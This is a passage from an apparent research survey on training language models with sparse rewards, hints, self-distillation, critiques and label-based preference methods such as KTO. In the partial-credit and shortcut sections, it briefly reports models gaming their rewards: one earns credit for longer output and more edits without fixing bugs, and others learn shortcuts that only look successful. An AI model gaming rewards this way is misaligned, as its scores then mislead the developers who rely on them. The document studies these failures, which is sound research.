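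Some easier puzzles didn't help. When the puzzles had two branches of five points, the model learned to explore only two branches. When they had five branches of two points, it learned to look the answer up directly in the list. Including all the sizes worked, so Prakash and Buvanesh recommend using every level of difficulty available.

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite in mathematics. They chose 256 hard problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed to solve in 128 attempts each, and added easier problems to some of the training sets. The table gives the single-attempt success rate on the hard problems and on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

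| Training set | Hard problems | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 48.1% |
| Hard problems only | 13.6% | 49.6% |
| Hard, plus 256 easy | 8.2% | 57.2% |
| Hard, plus 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 61.9% |
| Hard, with hints | 15.5% | 53.1% |
| Hard, with hints, plus 1,000 easy | 14.0% | 62.0% |

Without hints, adding easy problems made the model worse at the hard ones every time. Qu and colleagues attribute this to interference, meaning that training keeps improving the model on problems where it already earns rewards, and this can hold back its progress on others. When they trained the model on one hard problem and one easy one, learning sped up slightly if the two were closely related and slowed considerably if they were unrelated.

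That probably explains most of the disagreement. One search method solves every star puzzle, but competition problems need many different ideas, and practice on one problem may not help much with another. The easy problems were still useful to anyone who cared about the AIME score.

The result in the second row of the table is possible even though the model had failed each of these problems 128 times, because a problem with a true pass rate of 0.5 percent has about an even chance of producing 128 failures in a row. Qu and colleagues saw that a model training on a single hard problem often earned no reward until it happened to succeed once, after which it improved quickly.

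Even among tasks that give a signal, the choice of task affects how well a model learns. *Question Begets Question* (2026) generated new mathematics problems from old ones. When the model had solved the old problems in 8 to 15 of 16 attempts, it kept improving until the end of training. When it had solved them in only 1 to 7, it improved faster at first but then lost the whole gain. For programming, *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) built chains of easy, medium and hard versions of the same problem and found mild benefits that depended strongly on the order and balance of the training.

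### Partial credit

Partial credit gives failed attempts different scores, so an AI system can still learn from a group of failures. This relies on the score rising only when the work gets closer to success.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tried to teach several models to produce one line from a film. They first measured how often each model already produced the line, then trained the models with pass-or-fail rewards.

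| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.5% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5% | 10% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% |

The largest model in the table learned nothing, because it never produced the line. Clay and colleagues then gave Qwen3-1.7B partial credit based on how many insertions, deletions and substitutions would turn each attempt into the right line, and its success rate rose to nearly 50 percent. But for a version they had already taught to produce the line fairly often, partial credit worked worse than pass-or-fail rewards, probably because a near miss scored almost as high as the exact words.

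The assumption failed for Verma's bug-fixing model, which earned partial credit for longer output, more commands and more edits. This credit gave the failed attempts different scores, so training could continue, but the model could earn it without fixing anything. In another of Verma's projects, a model that searched for answers earned credit for words shared with the correct answer. Its reward stayed at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8 to 19.9 percent.

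Verma recommends rewarding things like good formatting only when the answer is also right. This stops a model from earning easy points with wrong answers, but it doesn't help a model that never gets the answer right, which is the problem partial credit was meant to solve.

### Grading each step

Clay and colleagues got their most striking result by grading the steps of a solution to one AIME problem, which asks how many pairs of integers x and y from −100 to 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The untrained model answered correctly in 3.9 percent of attempts. Pass-or-fail training raised that to 10.2 percent. When a second model also gave credit for any of five key parts of the solution, the figure rose to 92.2 percent.

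The second model could do this because the researchers knew the solution and had told it what to look for. They also trained and tested on the same problem, so the experiment shows that step grades can lead a model to an answer it rarely finds, but it is little evidence of the model's general mathematical ability. The grades didn't always lead to the correct answer, though. When Clay and colleagues first trained the model to avoid that answer, it went on to earn about 0.6 in step credit on average without ever reaching it.

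Most step graders have no solution to work from and must estimate the value of a step. One method, VinePPO, has the model finish the task several times from just before a step and from just after it. If more attempts succeed from after the step, the step was good. If none succeed from either point, the step scores zero. Prakash and Buvanesh found that this happened on the largest star puzzles, so VinePPO gave no signal there. On small puzzles, which the model solved about 20 percent of the time from the start, VinePPO needed fewer updates than ordinary pass-or-fail training.

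Prakash and Buvanesh also tried judging each step by whether a stronger model could finish the puzzle from there. The stronger models solved the large puzzles 65 and 85 percent of the time and gave a signal on at least about half of the steps. The learner still failed, and often filled its answers with repeated characters. They suspect that the stronger models were too different from the learner for their successes to be a useful guide.

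A model may already contain a rough step grader. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, identified a small set of values inside a model that rise when its reasoning makes unexpected progress and fall when it makes an error. They used these values to guide the model's search for an answer, not to train it. They found the values by running many continuations from each paragraph and checking which succeeded, so this method also requires the model to succeed sometimes already. A grader trained on such data can also be wrong, and training a model against it risks over-optimisation, as with any other reward model.

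### Hints

A developer who has a solution can show the model the beginning and ask it to finish. Zhu and Han had a stronger model write step-by-step solutions to the 147 problems that their small model could not solve. With no hint, the small model solved 2.2 percent of these problems within eight attempts. It solved 34 percent when given the first quarter of the solution and 54 percent when given the first half. Developers can therefore get almost any pass rate by changing the length of the hint, including the middling rates at which a model trained with GRPO learns most.

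Training then has to phase out the hints, because nobody will supply them when the model is in use. Each time the model returns to a problem, Zhu and Han's method picks a hint at random, from no hint up to the longest currently allowed. If at least half of the attempts pass, that hint becomes the new maximum. Otherwise the maximum stays the same, because a model that is improving quickly may well pass next time.

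Zhu and Han trained the model on 128 of the unsolved problems. Its average score on nine tests rose from 36.8 to 47.3 percent, compared with 44.3 percent for ordinary GRPO on all 2,000 problems. The hints required a much stronger model, and Zhu and Han dropped 11 of the 147 problems because the stronger model couldn't solve them either.

Qu and colleagues used the openings of existing solutions as hints, including solutions written by people, and chose the shortest opening that led to at least one success. Half of their training attempts at hard problems included hints. As the earlier table shows, the hints helped on the hard problems and almost cancelled the harm from adding easy problems.

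The researchers think the skill carries over because the model revisits the hint while it reasons, and so learns to succeed from points it could have reached alone. To test this, they told the model to continue without repeating or referring to the hint. With this instruction, it solved more problems with hints but fewer without them.

Training the model to imitate the complete solutions left it with a success rate of only 2 percent on the hard problems and lowered its AIME score from 48.1 to 33.9 percent. Qu and colleagues explain that people's written solutions look very different from the model's own reasoning, so copying them disrupts that reasoning. The same solutions helped when the model read only the opening and was rewarded for finishing the work itself.

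### Reusing rare successes

When only one attempt in several hundred passes, developers want the model to learn more from it. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation increases that attempt's effect on the model. The method in *DRIFT* includes training on a buffer of successful attempts. In *RAPID*, Huang, Anupam and colleagues (2025) collect a large batch of attempts and update the model from it four or eight times. Because each update changes the model, they reweight each attempt by how likely the current model would be to produce it, compared with the model that did. Their method cut training time by 11 to 34 percent.

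None of these methods helps before the first success, and updating the model too strongly on a few successes can do harm. Qu and colleagues raised the cap on updates so that the model could change more in response to its rare successes. Its choices became increasingly random, and it solved barely more of the difficult problems than it did with ordinary training.

### Why pass-or-fail training works anyway

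In Qu and colleagues' table, pass-or-fail rewards alone raised the AIME score from 48.1 to 61.9 percent, with no hints, step grades or partial credit.

AI systems can get far more verdicts than an author does. Zhu and Han's training ran for 1,200 steps, with 128 problems per step and eight attempts per problem, which comes to about 1.2 million verdicts. Checking an answer takes almost no time, although Verma notes that writing the attempts takes up most of the training time. An author might get a few dozen verdicts in a career, each on a different paper. GRPO also depends on comparing several attempts at the same task, and journals don't judge several versions of one paper side by side.

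The other condition for learning is that the model already succeeds sometimes. Clay and colleagues used demonstrations to raise the rate at which their models produced the film line to between 8 and 43 percent. Pass-or-fail training then raised the rate above 92 percent for all four models, including the one that had learned nothing before. Developers prepare models in much the same way. According to Verma, DeepSeek gave its reasoning model R1 a small set of worked examples before starting large-scale reinforcement learning, then repeated both stages using the model's own best answers as new examples.

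Models with similar starting pass rates can learn very different amounts. Qwen2-7B started at 3.5 percent and learned the film line almost perfectly, while another model that started at 3.9 percent made little progress on the AIME problem.

Researchers disagree about whether training on pass-or-fail rewards teaches a model anything new. Clay and colleagues discuss a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, who found that trained models do better on the first few attempts but untrained ones catch up when allowed many. On that view, training only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. The experiments with step grades and hints suggest that this limit comes largely from giving the model only a pass-or-fail verdict. On AIME problems, Zhu and Han's model beat the untrained one even when both had 256 attempts. But step grades and hints both draw on a solution somebody else had already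 found, so these experiments don't show that a model can get past the limit with verdicts alone.

A higher score after training doesn't prove that the model learned from the verdicts. Clay and colleagues trained one mathematics model on a narrow set of problems with random rewards, and its scores improved. They explain this by saying that random rewards mostly reinforce the answers a model already gives most often, which helps if those answers are usually right. Under similar training, another model, OLMo 3, fell from 86 to about 32 percent on school-level word problems. To show that the verdicts caused an improvement, researchers therefore need a comparison run with random verdicts.

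### Right answers reached by wrong steps

A pass shows that the final answer was right, but not how the model reached it. The equation in the AIME problem factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y) = 0. The first factor gives 67 pairs and the second gives 51. Both counts include the pair (0, 0), so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117. Suppose an attempt leaves out (0, 0) when counting the first set and gets 66. It then adds 51 without checking whether the sets overlap, and also gets 117. If the other seven attempts fail, GRPO gives both mistakes an advantage of 0.875.

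Two mistakes that cancel out on one problem usually won't on others, so training on many problems should remove most such mistakes. A shortcut that works on a whole class of tasks is harder to remove. The model that learned to explore only two branches could solve the two-branch puzzles that way, and a proper search would have earned it no more reward on them. The shortcut failed on the other half of its training puzzles, which had ten branches, but the model failed these so consistently that it could learn little or nothing from them.

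Automatic checks can miss poor work as well as poor reasoning. In *Tool-R0* (2026), one model writes practice tasks for another. Smaller models occasionally wrote tasks that passed every automatic check but were of little use for training. The researchers added checks on whether the tasks made sense, but warn that these may miss subtler failures.

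## How much does it help an AI system to be told what went wrong?

Several training methods from 2026 let a model learn from an error message or a critique as well as from the verdict. In some experiments these methods greatly raised the model's success rate. In others the extra feedback made no difference, and in a few the model ended up worse than it started.

### Scoring the same attempt twice

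Hübotter and colleagues call their method Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). Distillation usually means training one model to match the probabilities of a stronger one. SDPO doesn't need a stronger model, because a model that is shown the error message can often find a mistake it missed while writing.

In one of their examples, the task is to write a function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n. The model writes a range that ends at "n + 1", which in the Python language includes n. The feedback is "Don't include n." The training program then takes these steps:

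1. It adds the feedback to the model's prompt.
2. It runs the original attempt through the model again and records how probable each token now is. The model writes nothing new.
3. It compares these probabilities with the ones the model gave before it had the feedback.
4. It adjusts the model so that its probabilities without the feedback move toward its probabilities with it.

Most of the probabilities hardly change, since the complaint is irrelevant to the function's name or the word "return". The ones that do change are at the end of the range, where the mistake is.

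Let pₜ be the model's probabilities for the token at position t, given the task and the attempt so far. Let qₜ be its probabilities when the prompt also contains the feedback. Training reduces the loss

L = Σₜ KL(pₜ ‖ qₜ), where KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵥ p(v) log (p(v) / q(v))

The second sum runs over all possible tokens v. KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero only if they are identical. Training changes pₜ but holds qₜ fixed, because otherwise the model could reduce the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

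In effect, every possible token at every position gets its own advantage:

Aₜ(v) = log (qₜ(v) / pₜ(v))

In an invented example, the feedback lowers the probability of "+ 1" from 0.8 to 0.1 and raises that of a closing bracket from 0.1 to 0.8. The "+ 1" then gets an advantage of about −2.1, the bracket about +2.1, and the function's name roughly zero. GRPO would give all of these tokens the same advantage.

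In the standard version of SDPO, the feedback in the prompt is a successful attempt from the same group if there is one, and the error message only if there isn't. SDPO therefore teaches partly by demonstration, although the model wrote the demonstration itself.

### Results on code and science questions

Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on the 131 programming-contest problems in LiveCodeBench v6. Before this training, the model solved 27.9 percent of them. GRPO raised this to 41.2 percent and SDPO to 48.8 percent. SDPO matched GRPO's final score after a quarter as many attempts.

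Both methods trained and tested the model on the same 131 problems, as Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* Training used only half of the test cases for each problem, so the model couldn't pass by memorising the expected outputs. But the scores measure how well it learned these particular problems, and are weak evidence of how it would do on new ones.

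SDPO uses richer feedback than GRPO and also gives each token its own advantage. To separate the effects of these two differences, the researchers averaged SDPO's advantages into one number per attempt. This version did worse than full SDPO but still beat GRPO, so both differences help.

They also varied what the prompt contained when the model went over its attempt again.

| Feedback in the prompt | Accuracy after 60 steps |
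|---|---|
| Output from running the code | 39.9% |
| A successful attempt | 42.6% |
| Both kinds | 48.3% |
| Both kinds, plus the failed attempt | 44.5% |

Error messages alone helped less than successful attempts alone. The two probably work well together because they cover different problems. Successful attempts exist only for problems the model can already solve, but a failed program nearly always produces some output. Putting the failed attempt in the prompt made things worse. Before training, the model's new attempt produced exactly the same test output as its old one 30 percent of the time when it could see the old attempt, compared with 10 percent when it couldn't.

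When the environment returns only a score, SDPO can still use the successful attempts in a group as feedback on the failed ones. Hübotter and colleagues tested this with two models on four sets of science questions and one set of software tool-use tasks. Within five hours of training, SDPO reached an average of 70.2 percent, compared with 66.6 percent for GRPO.

GRPO beat SDPO in three of the ten comparisons. It scored higher in biology with both models (59.9 to 56.8 percent and 55.8 to 52.8 percent) and in tool use with one of them (65.0 to 62.1 percent). Most of SDPO's average lead comes from one comparison, in which Olmo3-7B-Instruct scored 80.0 percent on chemistry with SDPO and 56.7 percent with GRPO. Without that result, the average lead is about one point.

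SDPO has a clearer advantage on problems that the model has never solved. GRPO learns nothing from failed attempts at these problems, but SDPO can learn from the error messages, which are available from the first attempt. The researchers trained the model on one such problem at a time. For nine of the problems, the untrained model had less than a 3 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. On these problems, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2 percent of runs. Repeatedly sampling from the untrained model succeeded in 41.5 percent, and a long conversation in which the model could read feedback on its earlier attempts succeeded in 35.6 percent.

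A single error message was almost never enough for the model to solve these problems or a set of somewhat easier ones. At the start, its success rate was zero on 78 percent of them, even with the feedback in view. But the feedback moved enough probabilities in a useful direction for many small updates to produce a solution together.

### Getting the first attempt right

Song and colleagues found that ordinary training on an attempt, a critique and a second attempt does little to improve the model's first attempts. When a second attempt succeeds, training makes that answer more likely after a failed attempt and a critique, but doesn't directly make it more likely when the model has only the question.

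The first method trains the model to give the corrected answer straight after the question. The advantage of a corrected answer is its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts in the group. Suppose one of eight first attempts passes, and all eight second attempts pass once the model has read the critiques. If the method subtracted the average of the second attempts, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing. Subtracting the average of the first attempts gives each corrected answer an advantage of 0.875, so the model keeps learning until its first attempts succeed too.

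The second method trains the model to predict the critique from the question and the failed attempt, alongside the usual training on rewards. The model can then learn from every word of the critique, even when no attempt passes. Song and colleagues use a simplified mathematical model to argue that predicting criticism can improve the answers because it develops parts of the AI's internal representation that rare rewards barely affect.

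They tested both methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with critiques from a Qwen model about thirty times as large. The table gives the success rate on the first attempt, with no critique available.

| Task | Untrained | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | Imitating the corrected answer | Predicting the critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
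| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |

The first three tasks are logic and planning puzzles. On two of them, the new methods more than doubled the success rate. Binary Matrix is an exception to the general finding, because ordinary training on two attempts improved the first attempt almost as much as the new methods did.

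The gains in mathematics were small. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the improvement from 5.8 to 8.8 percent is about one more correct answer. Song and colleagues note that the training and test puzzles closely resembled each other, while the training and test mathematics problems did not. Another model graded story writing out of 10, and the average score was 6.8 with single-attempt GRPO, 8.8 with the first method and 8.4 with the second.

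The first method did worse when the researchers replaced each critique with a sentence indicating only whether the answer was correct, so the content of the critiques mattered. But some of the benefit may have come from the larger model's knowledge of how to solve the problems, and the experiment can't separate that from the benefit of learning where the mistake was.

### Three critiques of one mistake

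Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of critique in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* to find out which part of a critique helps. The first contained only a statement that the solution was incorrect. The second added the right answer, such as 7/25. The third was a step-by-step review of the solution for errors.

The researchers started with a model that had stopped improving with pass-or-fail training. It still failed 29 percent of the training problems on all four attempts. They gave it a critique of each failed solution and asked it to try again.

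| Critique | Failed problems solved on retrying | Average test score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 7.1% | 44.6% |
| Incorrect, with the right answer | 6.9% | 45.3% |
| Step-by-step account | 55.4% | 47.1% |

Giving the model the right answer helped no more than just saying "incorrect". A model given the correct answer, such as 7/25, still has to find the step that went wrong. The step-by-step accounts helped with more than half of the problems, even though the researchers counted only 60 percent of the accounts as valid.

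The last column shows the results of Critique-GRPO, a method that builds the critiques into training. If every attempt in a group fails, the model uses the critiques to generate new attempts. Some of these join the group, with successful ones preferred. Training then continues on pass-or-fail rewards, so the critiques affect the model only through the new attempts.

After training, the three versions' scores were much closer, possibly because a successful retry is equally useful whatever prompted it, and the model gets several retries per problem. All three did better than GRPO, which averaged 41.2 percent.

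Only part of that improvement came from the critiques. The researchers changed GRPO one piece at a time. Removing the penalty for drifting from the original model raised the average to 42.7 percent. Adding step-by-step critiques and one random retry raised it to 43.3, and choosing better retries raised it to 44.0. The largest increase, to 47.1, came from giving more weight to unlikely tokens in the retries. That change depends on the retries, so the 0.6-point gain from adding critiques probably understates their value.

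The comparison also depends heavily on one small test. On AMC 2023, the model solved 25 of the 40 problems with the full method and 16 with GRPO minus its penalty. That nine-problem gap accounts for almost two thirds of the difference between the two methods' averages across eight tests.

The critic doesn't need to be stronger than the learner. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B using its own critiques, and it averaged 68.1 percent. It averaged 68.3 percent when trained with step-by-step critiques from another model, and 63.8 percent with GRPO.

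### Execution feedback that added nothing

In *Surprisal-Guided Selection*, Barnes (2026) tried SDPO on five tasks from KernelBench, where a model writes programs for graphics chips and a test checks each program's correctness and speed. Barnes's model had about 120 billion parameters, far more than the models in the experiments above.

With the execution feedback in the prompt, 26.3 percent of the programs were both correct and faster than the reference program, compared with 30.4 percent with no feedback. The standard deviations over three runs were 8.6 and 7.6 points, so the two ranges overlap widely.

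Much of that variation affected both versions alike. The version with feedback scored 3.2, 5.0 and 4.4 points lower than the other in the three runs. But if feedback made no difference, the same version would still come out ahead in all three runs a quarter of the time. The experiment gives no sign that the feedback helped, and only weak evidence that it did harm. Because both versions used SDPO, the experiment also doesn't test whether SDPO is better than GRPO.

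The more plausible of Barnes's two explanations is that a model this large may already have learned most of what an error message could add. Barnes also suggests that feedback in words is redundant when a test already measures speed precisely, but this is hard to reconcile with the method, since SDPO replaces the reward with the change in token probabilities.

### Fewer expressions of doubt

SDPO has clearly hurt performance in mathematics. Kim, Luo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on about 14,000 problems and tested it on competitions it had not seen. GRPO raised its score on AIME 2024 from 54.7 to 56.0 percent. SDPO, with complete correct solutions as the feedback, lowered the score by about 40 percent.

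The researchers trace this to the loss of words such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe". These words often come just before a model goes back to check a step or tries another approach. A model given the solution has little need to do either. To measure the effect, the researchers gave the model 100 problems with different amounts of help and counted how often ten such words appeared in its answers.

| What the model could see | Score | Tokens per answer | Words of doubt per answer |
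|---|---|---|---|
| Only the problem | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| The solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer written with the solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The solution with all its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

SDPO trains the model to write with this confidence even when it can't see the solution. In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained the model to imitate 800 correct answers it had written. Its AIME score fell only slightly, from 54.8 to 51.0 percent, when it had written the answers without help, but fell to 20.2 percent when it had written them with the solution in view. Both sets contained only correct answers, so incorrect answers can't explain the larger drop.

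The researchers then ran GRPO with a penalty on the ten words. The answers became shorter and the scores fell, though by less than under SDPO. This is good evidence that suppressing doubt causes part of the damage. The drop could be smaller because the model expressed doubt in other ways, or because SDPO also does harm in some other way.

Hübotter and colleagues had counted the same change as an improvement. In their example, a chemistry question, the model trained with GRPO got the answer wrong after 5,549 tokens, which included "Wait" 25 times and a remark that it was going in circles. The model trained with SDPO answered correctly in 764 tokens.

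Kim, Luo and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in how varied the problems were. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions but only six main types, so a model can learn a routine for each type and has little need to reconsider. With 128 or fewer mathematics problems, the model also learned quickly under SDPO, and its answers became up to eight times shorter. With 512, SDPO fell behind GRPO even on the training problems. Whether the training set was small or large, SDPO made the model worse at unfamiliar competition problems than it had been before training.

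The damage can also compound if the training program keeps updating the version of the model that sees the solution, because that version becomes more confident too and trains the other version to be even more confident. Keeping the version that sees the solution fixed worked better in these mathematics experiments. On code, Hübotter and colleagues found that slow updates worked slightly better than none, but with immediate updates the training eventually broke down.

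The feedback in all these mathematics experiments was a correct solution or part of one. An error message reveals much less, so by this account it should suppress doubt less, but the experiments did not test that.

### Pulling a correct attempt toward another solution

A second explanation is that SDPO lowers the probability of correct attempts that differ from the solution the reviewing model sees. A problem may have several good solutions, but that model sees only one and tends to favour it.

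Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Rebellious Student*. They report that SDPO collapsed early in training on two base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions. On Qwen3-8B, SDPO raised the AIME 2024 score only from 25.2 to 26.9 percent, while GRPO raised it to 70.2 percent.

Their remedy is to reverse the signal. In successful attempts, it gives extra weight to tokens the model chose that would have been less likely if it had seen a solution. These include "wait" and "another", whereas seeing the solution makes words like "conclude" and "final" more likely. A small base model scored 22.5 percent on AIME with the reversed signal, compared with 15.0 percent with GRPO. The method made almost no difference for Qwen3-8B, which scored 70.6 percent.

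The researchers tested a method that applies SDPO only to failed attempts and GRPO to successful ones. It scored 15.4 percent on Qwen3-8B, well below SDPO and even below the untrained model, so interference with successful attempts is probably not the only problem. The researchers suspect that the two kinds of training pull the model in conflicting directions.

Another of their experiments suggests that the signal is better at finding important steps than at correcting them. The researchers inserted "Wait, let me reconsider" into the model's attempts at hard problems and let it continue. Inserting it where seeing a solution changed the model's probabilities most turned about 18 percent of wrong answers into right ones, twice as many as inserting it at a random point. The model's next choice mattered there, but training it toward the solution at that point might still not have improved its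 reasoning.

### Finding the step that failed

A critique can help only if the model understands it, and larger models are generally better at learning from text in a prompt. Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO was clearly better than GRPO on larger Qwen3 models, only slightly better on the smallest, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and worse on an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. For the smallest Qwen3 model, combining the advantage estimates from both methods worked better than SDPO alone, because the model interpreted the feedback too unreliably.

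The model also has to connect the feedback to something it did. An error message may show that a program rejected an input it should have accepted, but the mistake that caused this may be many lines earlier. In *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had models make only one attempt at a time, so SDPO had no successful attempts from a group to use and depended on the error output.

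Their own method has the model write a short explanation of each failure before it goes over the attempt again. The method also keeps a list of general lessons from past failures, which the researchers call a playbook, and saves successful solutions for later. The table gives the share of problems the models solved completely.

| Task | Untrained | SDPO | With reflection, playbook and saved solutions |
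|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that find a colour pattern | 0.4% | 1.0% | 35.8% |
| Simulating bouncing objects, easy | 0% | 1.0% | 4.3% |
| Simulating bouncing objects, medium | 1.0% | 2.0% | 7.3% |
| Labelling terms in financial filings | 39.3% | 40.9% | 53.7% |

SDPO made very little use of the raw error output. On the pattern task, it raised the share of test cases that the programs passed from 25 to 38 percent, but almost none of the programs passed every case. The full method passed 77 percent of test cases. That fell to 51 percent without the written explanations, and to about 60 percent without either the playbook or the saved solutions.

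In the financial task, the model succeeded often enough from the start to learn from its successes. A version of SDPO that also trained on those successes reached 50.3 percent, so reflection and the other additions contributed only about three points there.

One pattern problem shows how the explanations work. The program has to read a row of coloured symbols and accept any row that contains blue, red, blue, red in that order. The model's first program referred to a state that didn't exist and failed every test case. The model wrote down the rule that a program must declare every state it uses.

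The model's second program passed 84 percent of the cases but rejected any row that began with green, even if the pattern came later. According to the explanation, the fault was in the first state, and a program should skip symbols outside the pattern. The model applied that lesson too broadly in its third program, which passed 96 percent but got stuck in a loop when the row ran out. The model then added that a program should reject a row that ends before the pattern is complete, and its fourth program passed every case.

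A partial score would have shown the progress from 0 to 84 to 96 percent, but not that the model should skip green symbols or that its correction had caused the loop.

The method learned faster than GRPO early in training, using one attempt per problem where GRPO used eight. Its results later got worse on the easier bouncing-objects task. Zhang, Li and colleagues therefore suggest using reflection until a model succeeds fairly often, then switching to GRPO, which is more stable once there are successes to compare.

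## What is lost when people supervise AI with labels and scores instead of critiques?

When developers train a model on people's judgements, those judgements can take several forms.

| What a person gives | What remains unclear |
|---|---|
| A choice between two answers | Whether either answer is good, and why one is better |
| A good-or-bad label or a score | Why the answer is good or bad |
| A critique | How much each point counts in the overall judgement |

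RLHF usually relies on choices between two answers, known as preference pairs. Developers train a reward model to give each answer a score r, so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people will choose:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If a reward model scores answer A at 3 and answer B at 1, it predicts that people will choose A 88 percent of the time. Scores of 103 and 101 would give the same prediction. Comparing pairs of answers to a question therefore shows how the answers rank, but not whether the best one is any good.

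Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves.

### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

A preference pair requires someone to compare two answers to the same question. A label needs only one answer, and users give labels whenever they click thumbs up or thumbs down. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a way to train on such labels directly, in *KTO*. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and feel losses more strongly than gains.

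For each labelled answer, let r be the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer has become since training began. An answer that has doubled in probability has an r of about 0.69. Let z be the average of r over the model's own answers, which measures how far the model has drifted overall. Training tries to increase

σ(β(r − z)) for a good answer, and σ(β(z − r)) for a bad one,

where β controls how quickly the value levels off. The reference point is z. Ethayarajh and colleagues explain that a crude change, one that raises the probability of good answers by shifting the whole model, raises z too and gains nothing. The model has to learn what sets the good answers apart.

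The standard version gives gains and losses equal weight, despite its name. For most tasks, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the good answers 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones.

To compare KTO with DPO, the researchers split each preference pair into one "good" answer and one "bad" answer. On school-level mathematics problems, a model trained with KTO scored 53.5 percent, and one trained with DPO scored 40.0 percent. KTO still scored 50.0 percent when it used only one answer from each pair. On a programming test, the two methods scored almost the same, at 30.9 and 30.1 percent. In another experiment, KTO still did better than DPO after the researchers discarded 90 percent of the good answers.

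Replacing pairs with labels therefore seems to lose little. One reason may be that answers whose r is far from z have little effect on training in KTO. When β(r − z) is 5 or −5, an answer has about a fortieth of the effect it has at 0. This limits the damage from wrong labels, but an answer may also be far from z because it is correct and difficult, in which case the model fails to learn something it needed to.

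KTO may also work better when people disagree. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer answer A and 40 percent prefer B. With β at 0.1, a model that fits DPO's objective perfectly will still write B more often than A if the original model was more than about 58 times as likely to write B. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that, with equal weights, a KTO update makes A more likely relative to B.

*Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes a 2025 alternative to KTO, Binary Classifier Optimization, which trains the model to sort good answers from bad and gets a useful signal from more of the examples. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) uses KTO as a baseline for a method that labels each function in a program as well as the whole program.

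The choice of examples can matter more than the choice of method. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained a model with KTO to summarise Reddit posts. A judge model rated its summaries above the reference summaries 81 percent of the time on Reddit posts, but only 51 percent on news articles. The researchers then trained on news articles, labelling a larger model's summaries "good" and the reference summaries "bad", and the news figure rose to 83 percent. Some of that gain may be specific to the test, because training had labelled the same kind of reference summary bad. The model's outputs also became less varied.

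### Early training on written feedback

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) reports that in 2022 Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues had a language model write improved answers using written feedback, then trained a model to produce those answers directly. Song and colleagues used much the same method when they trained on corrected answers. The feedback reaches the trained model only through the improved answers, so any point the rewriting misses is lost.

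In *TEXT2GRAD*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to use more of the critique. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote a critique of each answer and then marked the phrases that the critique praised or faulted. A smaller reward model learned to do both. During training, each token in a praised phrase earned +1, each token in a faulted phrase earned −1, and the rest earned 0.

The table compares this method, Text2Grad, with a later version of Scheurer's approach and with ordinary training on one score per answer. The figure for summaries measures their overlap with human-written ones, from 0 to 1. The last column shows how often a judge model preferred each method's answers to a reference model's.

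| Training | Summaries | Programs that pass | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score per answer | 0.262 | 62.5% | 32.4% |
| Imitating improved answers | 0.259 | 62.3% | 30.1% |
| Text2Grad, marks without a written explanation | 0.275 | 59.2% | 28.6% |
| Text2Grad | 0.291 | 66.1% | 34.7% |

Imitating improved answers did no better than training on scores. Marking phrases without first explaining what was wrong did worse than a single score on two of the three tasks. Locating the error helped greatly with the combination lock, but the lock always pointed to the right digit. The reward model was less reliable when trained without explanations. On code, a judge model compared the phrases that the two versions of the reward model marked. It preferred those from the version trained with explanations 72 percent of the time, and those from the version trained without them 21 percent.

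Marking more of the answer didn't help either. When GPT-4o labelled tokens individually, it marked about 70 percent of them, many of little importance, and the summary figure fell to 0.196.

### An expert with little time

Ye and Benton consider tasks that only a few experts can judge well, and where those experts have time to read only a small fraction of what a model writes. A weaker but cheaper reward model, the proxy, scores the rest. Training goes in rounds:

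1. The model trains against the proxy's scores.
2. The expert writes comments on a sample of the model's latest answers and scores them.
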